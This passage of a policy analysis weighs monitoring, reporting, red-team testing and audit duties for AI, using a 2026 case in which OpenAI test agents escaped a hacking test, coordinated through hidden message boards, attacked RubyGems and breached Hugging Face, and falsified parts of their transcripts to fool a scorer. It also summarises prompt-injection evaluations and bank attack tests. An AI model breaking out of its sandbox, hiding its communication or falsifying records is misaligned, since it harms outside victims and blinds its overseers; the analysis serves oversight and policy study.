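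Developers and cloud providers can see more, because the model runs on their machines. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI systems in use and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. For those 15, a law could require wider use of existing tools. That rating means that a major provider runs the underlying technology, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the technology catches. Ansari also assigned the ratings alone, and a second person checked seven of them.

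The ratings also assume that the company running the AI cooperates and that the user has low or medium skill. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where no provider keeps a log. A duty on providers would therefore cover a hospital that rents its assistant from a large company but miss an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home, leaving the victim's records as the only useful ones.

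## The OpenAI agent intrusion of 2026 as a test of voluntary monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to find and exploit software flaws only inside ExploitGym, a closed test of hacking skill. The case is a rough test of light-touch governance because OpenAI had decided for itself how to monitor its tests and when to stop them. Both companies have published detailed timelines, and outside researchers later found earlier episodes, so readers can compare when each party could have noticed a problem with when it did.

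### Warnings before the breach

The first known probing of Hugging Face came two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, an agent that needed a missing file looked for it on Hugging Face on 13 May, using a user's access token that was already public. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed at the time.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not describe any response to these observations.

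On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were using the same internal service to swap messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

The agents' traffic knocked the service out late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI reacted much more firmly this time. It took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and told the supplier about the underlying flaw. But it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

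Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC). They first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation nonprofit METR with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

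### How each company found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its detection system uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The last attacker action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The dwell time, counted from the first extraction of data, was therefore at most about two and a half days. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers four and a half days because it includes the agents' earlier steps on other companies' systems.

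It could have been shorter. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been and nobody put them together. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. When its analysts investigated the attack, commercial AI models refused to process the data, apparently because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the analysts switched to a downloadable model on their own machines.

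Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not whose. It reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and worked out that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

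Reuters had already reported much of this in July, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not reply when Reuters asked what they were. The story's main claim, that OpenAI took about a week to notice, fits OpenAI's later account. By the dates in that account, the company recognised its role nine days after the breach began and seven days after it ended.

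The two accounts differ on smaller points. Reuters' sources said the companies first discussed the hack around 20 July, which is compatible with a customer's inquiry on 17 July. They also said that staff had found clues in the logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish why anyone was looking. OpenAI credits the automatic alert, but no outsider has confirmed this, because OpenAI's handling was outside the scope of METR's review.

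### What outside researchers found in September

On 11 and 12 May, AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. The RubyGems team noticed almost at once and closed new registrations for four days. Security companies thought it was an ordinary malicious campaign, but they were puzzled that the packages were collecting public data from British local councils. Four months later Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), who work with the nonprofit research group Nightingale Collective, traced the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, partly because hundreds had "oai" in their names. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own and said they had been carrying out "benign tasks".

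A week earlier, Nightingale had shown that OpenAI agents used an abandoned German wiki as a message board in May and June. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. The day after that report, OpenAI wrote that it was time to define standards for when and how it shares such incidents, according to Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026). The RubyGems attack was still undisclosed at the time.

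Later in September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the 13 May probing had gone further than OpenAI's August report described. Agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent the company's servers oddly formatted files, apparently to look for weaknesses, though he found no sign that they got in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

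OpenAI's own review was also finding cases. On 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and with census data, all of it public. The same day, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), the AI research lab Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had made a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education site.

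The table shows who is known to have first noticed each main event. Each day in the second column is the earliest that the published accounts support.

| Event | Began | Noticed | By whom | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of packages at RubyGems | 11 May | 12 May | RubyGems | 1 day |
| Use of the German wiki | 11 May | 4 September | Outside researchers | 116 days |
| Probing of Hugging Face | 13 May | By 26 August | OpenAI, in a later review | Up to 105 days |
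| Disallowed internet access | By 26 May | About 26 May | OpenAI | Unclear |
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal service | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI | 9 days |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | At most 2.5 days |
| Attack on OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI | Hours |

OpenAI was the first to notice what its agents did inside its own network, but what they did to other organisations emerged through the victims, through outsiders or in reviews months later. Even the sighting in late May came after agents had been reaching outside services for about three weeks, as the first RubyGems package dates from 5 May.

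### Similar cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in early September. The Indian Express reported the same month that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

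A developer that announces an intrusion may have caught it through monitoring at the time, or its staff may have found it later in a search of old logs prompted by the Hugging Face case. A late search is still useful, but it would mean that live monitoring had missed the intrusion. Anthropic and Meta made their announcements only after July, so late searches seem likely in at least some of these cases. These cases should not count as successes for voluntary monitoring unless the developers can show alerts from the time.

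According to Engadget, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that agents had escaped from test environments because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside firm that helped with their testing. A monitoring duty limited to a developer's own computers would not have covered those tests. A reporting duty might have helped, because a prompt report from one company could have led the others to check their own tests.

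The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents at the major developers, but that count combines escapes with faked results and other actions against users' wishes.

### Legal duties that already applied

OpenAI was subject to some binding rules in July. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* observes, those duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, and one of its agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server.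 The EU duties may cover that smaller part of the attack if the model was on sale in Europe by then. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, because its power to do so began on 2 August 2026.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses the risk of an internal model getting round oversight. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition is narrow. Most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but mainly to fool an automatic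 scorer during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether that qualifies.

Later, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states told it to preserve documents. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the federal law against computer break-ins. That law generally requires intent, which may be absent when nobody ordered the intrusion.

### Which delays a stricter duty would have shortened

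This case can show where the process failed between logging and response, and therefore which duties could have helped. But a single case is not enough to calculate a detection rate. It also can't prove that a strict regime would have done better, since no similar developer was working under one at the time.

A duty to monitor would have made the most difference in May. OpenAI had software that checked its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but used it mainly on internal coding rather than on training and tests. The probing of Hugging Face, the wiki edits and the RubyGems attack all happened during training or testing. A duty to monitor those stages might have cut detection delays from around four months to days. The AI Act's logging and monitoring duties for high-risk systems would not have done so, because they apply to systems in use.

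The other long gap in monitoring lasted about eleven and a half days, from 8 July, when agents regained internet access, to the alert of 19 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, or by early on 10 July at the latest. The estimate is plausible but favourable to OpenAI, which improved its search for this behaviour after learning what had happened. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for this monitoring, which matters because sources told Reuters that the company runs many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

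Monitoring also needs accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors use a record separate from those transcripts. A monitoring duty would be better if it required such a record.

More monitoring would have changed little on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The tool had raised the alert, and responders had read it and understood a good part of it, but the run continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is right for much of July but only partly explains the failure in June, when OpenAI lacked a rule about who had to be told of such an alert and what had to happen next.

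It has since written one. When a severe alert goes out, the teams that receive it are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the run if someone had classed the alert as severe. The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If notifying staff and deciding what to do had each taken half an hour, the pause would have come at about 13:00, before agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

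OpenAI did pause after the alert of 5 July, and it found and repaired a serious compromise, but agents were on the internet again within about a day of the restart. An escalation duty would therefore have to cover the restart too, by requiring approval from a named person who has seen the earlier warnings. OpenAI now plans to define who makes these decisions, and supporters of light-touch rules can fairly point out that it is doing so without a law. However, the changes came only after the breach, and no other developer has to copy them.

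Escalation also depends on staff being willing to raise concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the attack. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to the incident or to the staff members' contact with METR. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say that abrupt firings leave colleagues afraid to speak up. The dismissals came too late to explain the missed warnings, and the public cannot judge the reasons for the dismissals. Legal protection for staff who escalate would make the rule depend less on trust in management.

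A duty to report would have done little to shorten the intrusion, because Hugging Face ended it three days before publishing anything and did not know whom to warn. Faster publication might have led OpenAI to connect the intrusion with its own agents up to three days sooner, but OpenAI knew of the intrusion by 17 July and still did not make the connection until 20 July. California's 15-day limit, counted from 20 July, would have expired on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident.

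Reporting could have helped earlier, but only if it covered near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a law had required a report within 15 days of each internal warning:

- A report on the sighting of about 26 May would have been due by 10 June, a month before the breach.
- A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.
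- A report on the compromise found on 5 July would have been due on 20 July, the day OpenAI recognised its role anyway.

Under a six-hour reporting deadline like India's, all three reports would have arrived before the breach. Someone at the receiving agency would still have had to read them, see the danger and either warn likely targets or order a stop.

The RubyGems case shows the difference between monitoring and reporting more clearly. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, says that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or knew about it and chose not to tell the victim. A monitoring duty would address only the first problem, while the second requires a duty to report. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' role from Nightingale. If so, a law that required only reporting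 would not have informed RubyGems any sooner. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make developers publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Outsiders could then search those records for attacks the developer had missed.

### Whether ordinary security practice would have been enough

Several security companies think the case calls for no new kind of defence. Elastic, which sells detection software, maintains that its existing rules cover the types of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. Sophos, another vendor, argues that basic measures such as limiting access and rehearsing incident response still decide the outcome. A third company, noze, blames three ordinary misconfigurations for turning a limited compromise into a serious one. If they are right, legislators could enforce general cybersecurity rules without regulating AI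 specifically.

Much of this is persuasive. Both companies had tools that raised signals, and both could have acted on them without new technology. The vendors are less convincing when they imply that their products would have stopped the attack, because matching a rule to a known attack is much easier than detecting the attack as it happens. According to SANS, the early probes at Hugging Face were weak signals, each below the level at which staff would normally escalate. Lowering that level would have caught them but also produced more false alarms. The case for ordinary practice is also consistent with making it compulsory. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both free to follow it, and both left gaps that they closed only after the attack.

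Good practice by the victim is also limited when the attacker is another company's runaway agent, because the victim cannot switch it off. The RubyGems team roughly followed standard advice. It noticed the attack within a day, closed registrations and removed more than 500 malicious packages. OpenAI could have switched off the agents, but apparently did not know they were there. The agents uploaded five more packages on 26 and 27 May, and another 83 on 18 June.

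## What compulsory attack tests find and what they miss

Unlike the OpenAI case, a staged attack can yield a detection rate, because the testers record everything they do. Financial supervisors in the UK and the European Union have detailed rules for ordering such attacks on banks. Tests of AI systems have a shorter history, and their results depend heavily on who carries out the attack.

### Which firms face a test

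The British scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority use it for large banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure such as payment systems. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm is tested when supervisors request it as part of their regular oversight, when they request it after an incident, or when the firm asks for a test and they agree. The criteria include no fixed interval between tests. A supervisor's request is less voluntary than it sounds, because it comes from the authority that oversees both the firm and the repairs after the test.

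EU law is more explicit. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the financial firms that authorities select must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, on the live systems that support their critical functions. An authority can ask a particular firm to test more or less often. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which took effect in July 2025, sets out who has to take part by default:

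- banks that regulators class as systemically important, globally or nationally;
- payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years;
- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which settle and guarantee trades;
- the largest trading venues and insurers.

Authorities can excuse a firm on this list or add one that is not on it. They can excuse a firm, for example, if its technology is not mature enough, because an attack on live systems can crash them or corrupt data. But the firms excused for this reason may be the ones with the weakest monitoring.

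The EU rules copy an existing method, TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains and firms can also use voluntarily. Making the tests compulsory brings in firms that would not have volunteered and obliges all tested firms to show the authority their results and repair plans. Researchers could compare firms just above the €150 billion threshold with firms just below it, but there are probably too few payment firms of that size for a reliable result.

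### From the first notice to the repair plan

The EU regulation sets most of the timetable.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Firm submits a project plan and names a leader for the test | Within 3 months of the authority's notice |
| Firm submits the scope, which its board must approve | Within 6 months of the notice |
| Outside specialists research likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
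| Testers attack live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders report, and both sides replay the attack | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Firm submits a summary and a repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete |

A firm that used all of this time would take about 14 months, plus the authority's review time. A firm notified in July 2025 might therefore not have submitted its repair plan until around September 2026, so there is little experience yet with the compulsory version.

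A small control team inside the firm runs the test, and almost nobody else there may know about it. The security staff who defend the firm learn of it only when the attack is over. Participants use a code name for the test where they can. The European Commission says staff who knew of a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would distort the result.

The researchers propose scenarios for how real attackers might attack the firm, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires these to include threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One scenario may be an attack that no known attacker has yet carried out. A bank could use this scenario to test an attack on its own AI assistant, but it is not required to.

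The testers then try to reach agreed targets, such as access to a payment system. If they get stuck, the control team can help them, for instance by giving them access to an internal network. This help lets them test internal systems that strong outer defences would otherwise leave untested, but it also means that reaching a target does not prove an outsider could have done so alone. Real attackers, however, have more time than the testers and can bribe or threaten employees, which the testers are not allowed to do. These limits bias the test in the opposite direction from the help, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

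If an employee notices the attack, the control team hears of it and, where necessary, stops the alarm from spreading, because the firm might otherwise call the police or warn other banks about a simulated attack. So the test covers detection and the first internal steps of escalation, but it doesn't show whether a warning would have reached the outside bodies that need it. In the Hugging Face case, the gap between the two companies was one of the main causes of delay.

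Afterwards the defenders write their own report, listing what they detected at each step of the attack and the log entries that show it. The two teams then go through the attack together and try out alternatives. In the repair plan, the firm must explain the cause of each weakness, name who will fix it, and give an expected completion date. The regulation sets a deadline for the plan but not for the repairs. The tests have no pass mark, and the ECB calls them "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

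CBEST works in much the same way. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives an average of nine to 12 months per test, with about 14 weeks for the attack phase. The 2016 edition gave an average of six to seven months. Tests this long are expensive, which is one reason the ECB treats three years as the normal interval between tests. A bank might replace its AI assistant several times in that period, and the old result would be weak evidence about the new assistant.

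The firm hires the testers itself, which gives it some room to influence the result. The Bank of England asks testers to report a firm that leaves weak systems out of the test, tips off its security team or presses them for a favourable report. The last two would be hard for a supervisor to spot without the testers' help. The Bank also urges firms to change testers between tests, and its supervisors will now ask for an explanation when a firm has not.

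### What the British tests found in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments, in which testers successfully used 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Several of the weaknesses it describes concern detection. Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring or alerts, which made them less able to notice attacks early. Some failed to notice data leaving their systems. Others inspected their network traffic so weakly that attackers could blend in with normal activity or open outside connections from unmonitored devices.

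The figure of 469 counts only the tactics that succeeded. The Bank does not publish how many tactics failed or how many of the 469 the defenders noticed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate or a detection rate. A tactic can succeed and still set off an alarm, as when a tester logs in with a stolen password and an analyst sees the login ten minutes later. The report is still good evidence that serious gaps exist at large, closely supervised firms.

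In the same report, the firms also rated their own threat intelligence, meaning how well they collect and use information about attackers. On average they exceeded their targets in all four areas, and most rated themselves highest for day-to-day operations, which includes detecting and analysing threats. The attack tests, however, found alerts that did not work properly. Both results can be right, because threat intelligence is different from monitoring, but a regulator relying on self-assessment would have been reassured by these ratings. This is the best argument in the British evidence for requiring attack tests instead of questionnaires.

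### Whether the same faults return

The Bank published similar reports for 2023 and 2024, and many of the faults appear in more than one of them.

| Fault | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak separation between parts of the network | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Passwords or other credentials left where attackers could find them | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Poorly tuned detection on computers and servers | – | Listed | Listed |
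| Failure to notice data theft | – | Listed | Listed |
| Weak inspection of network traffic | – | Listed | Listed |
| Missing logs, or logs kept too briefly | Listed | – | – |
| Incident response exposed to the attackers | Listed | Listed | – |
| Failure to contain the testers after detecting them | – | Listed | – |

The Bank of England called weaknesses in corporate networks a recurring issue in its 2023 findings. The 2024 and 2025 reports describe the problem with traffic inspection in almost the same words. A critic of compulsory testing could fairly ask what a decade of tests has achieved if large banks still leave passwords in shared files.

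The answer depends on which firms took the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervisors test 13 new firms every year, and that each firm has ten serious faults before its test and repairs six afterwards. Three annual reports in a row would describe firms with ten faults, even though all 39 firms had since repaired six. Some firms probably appear in more than one of the real reports, but the Bank does not say how many firms in each report had taken a test before.

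Attackers also change their methods. Testers copy what criminals and state hackers currently do, so a firm could improve steadily and still do no better each year because the tests had become harder. Firms also have little time to learn from the published findings. The 2024 findings came out on 13 December of that year, according to *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024) on the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. Since a test takes most of a year, many of the 2025 tests were probably being planned before other firms could act on those findings.

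Differences between the reports are just as hard to interpret. Missing logs are no longer listed after 2023, and poorly tuned detection appears in 2024. Firms may have started to log more and then struggled to tune their detection, as one would expect if they were required to keep logs but had no more analysts. It could equally be that the Bank's staff chose different examples. The 2023 report notes that its examples come from individual findings, so an entry in the table may be based on a single firm.

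The same documents contain some evidence of success. In 2023, some firms removed the testers from their networks before they could affect an important service, and more mature firms were more likely to disrupt even sophisticated attacks. In the Bank of England's 2024 findings, however, some firms detected the testers but could not contain them. Neither report shows whether earlier tests were the reason some firms did better.

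There is no comparison group of similar, untested firms. Such a group is hard to find because the test itself measures detection, so untested firms have no score. Supervisors could address this by randomly choosing the order in which firms take their first test. After three years, researchers could give the same scenarios to firms taking their second test and firms taking their first, then compare how many attacks each group noticed. This would cost little more than the present programme, since supervisors have to choose an order anyway.

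### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AI systems

The results from finance, like the evidence on network monitoring, apply better to attacks carried out with AI and to stray AI agents than to prompt injection. The Bank's 2025 report already lists AI automation among the techniques of the most capable attackers, whom testers have to copy. But a bank can complete a threat-led test without anyone attacking its AI assistant, and a tester who does attack it needs methods that work against that particular model.

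In January 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much the choice of attack matters in tests of hijacking, meaning prompt injection against AI agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used a public set of tests in which an agent doing ordinary office tasks comes across planted instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against the same model, and the best succeeded in 81%.

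Only the attacks changed between the two tests, not the agent. A company required to test its agent against a list of known attacks could truthfully have reported that 11% succeeded and met its legal duty, while a determined attacker would have succeeded four times out of five. The model is long out of date, so neither figure describes current products, but the gap between them shows how far a test with old attacks can understate the danger.

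In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem when they tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had largely relied on fixed attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence does. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes in response to the defence, and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Some of these defences were filters that try to recognise malicious text, so a filter's detection rate against last year's attacks may be almost useless for predicting how well it will detect new ones.

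Both studies assume a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves many attempts and a lot of computing power, but someone attacking a hospital's assistant from outside might get only a few tries before an analyst became suspicious. An adaptive attack usually fails many times before it succeeds, and each failure can leave a trace in the logs, so an operator that watches for repeated failures may catch an attacker whose final message would have passed every filter. This protection disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere, for example on a downloaded copy of the same model.

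Neither study measured whether anyone noticed the attacks in a working organisation. An agent can resist an attack without alerting the defender, or it can obey the attacker while a separate monitor warns the staff. A compulsory test of an AI system would need to report both how often the attacks succeeded and how often somebody noticed them, because a regulator could otherwise assume that a model that resists attacks is also well monitored.

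Fixed attacks still have a place in the rules because they are cheap to run, operators can repeat them after every update, and they allow a fair comparison between products. About a year after its first evaluation, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were still more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. In September 2025 it had found that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. Such a ranking can help a hospital choose a supplier, but only an adaptive test comes close to showing how the better model would fare against an attacker who had spent a month studying it.

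The result of an adaptive test depends on the testers' skill as well as the system's security. A hospital that hires a mediocre red team will probably score better than one that hires an excellent team, so a rule that punished bad scores would encourage firms to look for weak testers. The European approach in finance avoids much of this problem by setting no pass mark and requiring testers to have a minimum level of experience. It would also suit AI, provided that the authority could still act against a firm that left serious weaknesses unrepaired.

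### How much a clean test proves

A test in which every attack fails looks like proof of safety. How much it proves depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then:

chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that testers attack a hospital's assistant 300 times and never succeed. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 4.9% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

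| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack success rate just under 1% may still be too high. An attacker who can try 100 times, with a 1% chance each time, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending a message takes almost no effort, so a hospital should expect repeated attempts, and a legal standard would have to specify how many the system must withstand.

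The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts consist of ten different attacks, each repeated 30 times, and the assistant always responds to the same attack in the same way, the testers have in effect made only ten attempts, and the upper limit is 26%. Real models are less predictable, so the correct limit is somewhere between that and the figure for 300 independent attempts. In CAISI's evaluation, repeating each attack up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded. Some of the malicious tasks must therefore have been much harder to achieve than others, and the testers learned less from repeating an attack on a hard task than they would have from trying a new one. A test report should state both the number of different attacks and the total number of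 attempts.

Even 300 independent attempts support the 1% limit only for attackers like those in the test. No calculation can extend it to more skilled attackers, as the jump from 11% to 81% shows. The limit also applies only to the version the testers attacked, so an update to the model, its instructions or its permissions can invalidate it. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and if they behave better when they do, a clean result is weaker evidence of how they will act in real use. This last problem matters most when the test is meant to show whether an agent would break into other systems by itself.

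By the same arithmetic, a single threat-led test cannot establish a bank's detection rate. If the defenders notice all three scenarios, and each counts as one independent attempt, the supervisor can rule out only miss rates above 63%, so the bank might still miss more than half of all real attacks. The steps within a scenario provide more data, but they are not independent, because an analyst who has noticed one step will look for the next.

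Pooling results across banks would give a more precise picture of detection. Thirteen banks with three scenarios each make 39 attempts, and if the defenders noticed every one, the upper limit on the average miss rate would fall to about 7%. In practice they would miss some, and the pooled results would then give an estimate of the group's detection rate rather than just a limit. EU authorities will soon have the data, because the defenders' report from each test lists which of the testers' steps they detected. The authorities could publish the totals, how long detection took and how much help the testers received, without naming any bank.

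## Who chooses the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor may see

An external auditor checks whether a firm's controls exist and work. Audits seldom catch an attack in progress, but they raise the detection rate indirectly. For instance, an auditor may find that a hospital's AI assistant keeps no record of the documents it reads, and the hospital then fixes this. The auditor must be able to see the fault and be willing to report it. A law that makes audits compulsory can still fail to ensure either if the audited firm picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides what evidence to hand over.

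Nobody has run an experiment on this with AI. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### A randomised test of auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to undergo an outside audit every year. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's water and air, and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, but the rules were otherwise strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

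Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. They made four changes:

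- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

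The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat checks at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit in 73% of cases, compared with 19% for the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

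The table combines all pollutants. Its last column is the auditors' figure divided by the colleges' figure, which gives the largest share of violations the auditors could have reported correctly.

| | Readings above the limit, repeat checks | Readings above the limit, auditors | Violations reported, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 44.3% | 15.5% | 35% |
| Random assignment, common pool, repeat checks | 38.5% | 33.1% | 86% |

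Some false reporting continued in the reformed group, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

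The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which is some evidence, though weaker, that the bonuses had an effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have worked alone, since an auditor whom nobody checks can simply keep the extra money.

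The reform also cut pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group about six months after the last audit visits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants with small violations had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

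Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings a benefit of $7,300. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI audits

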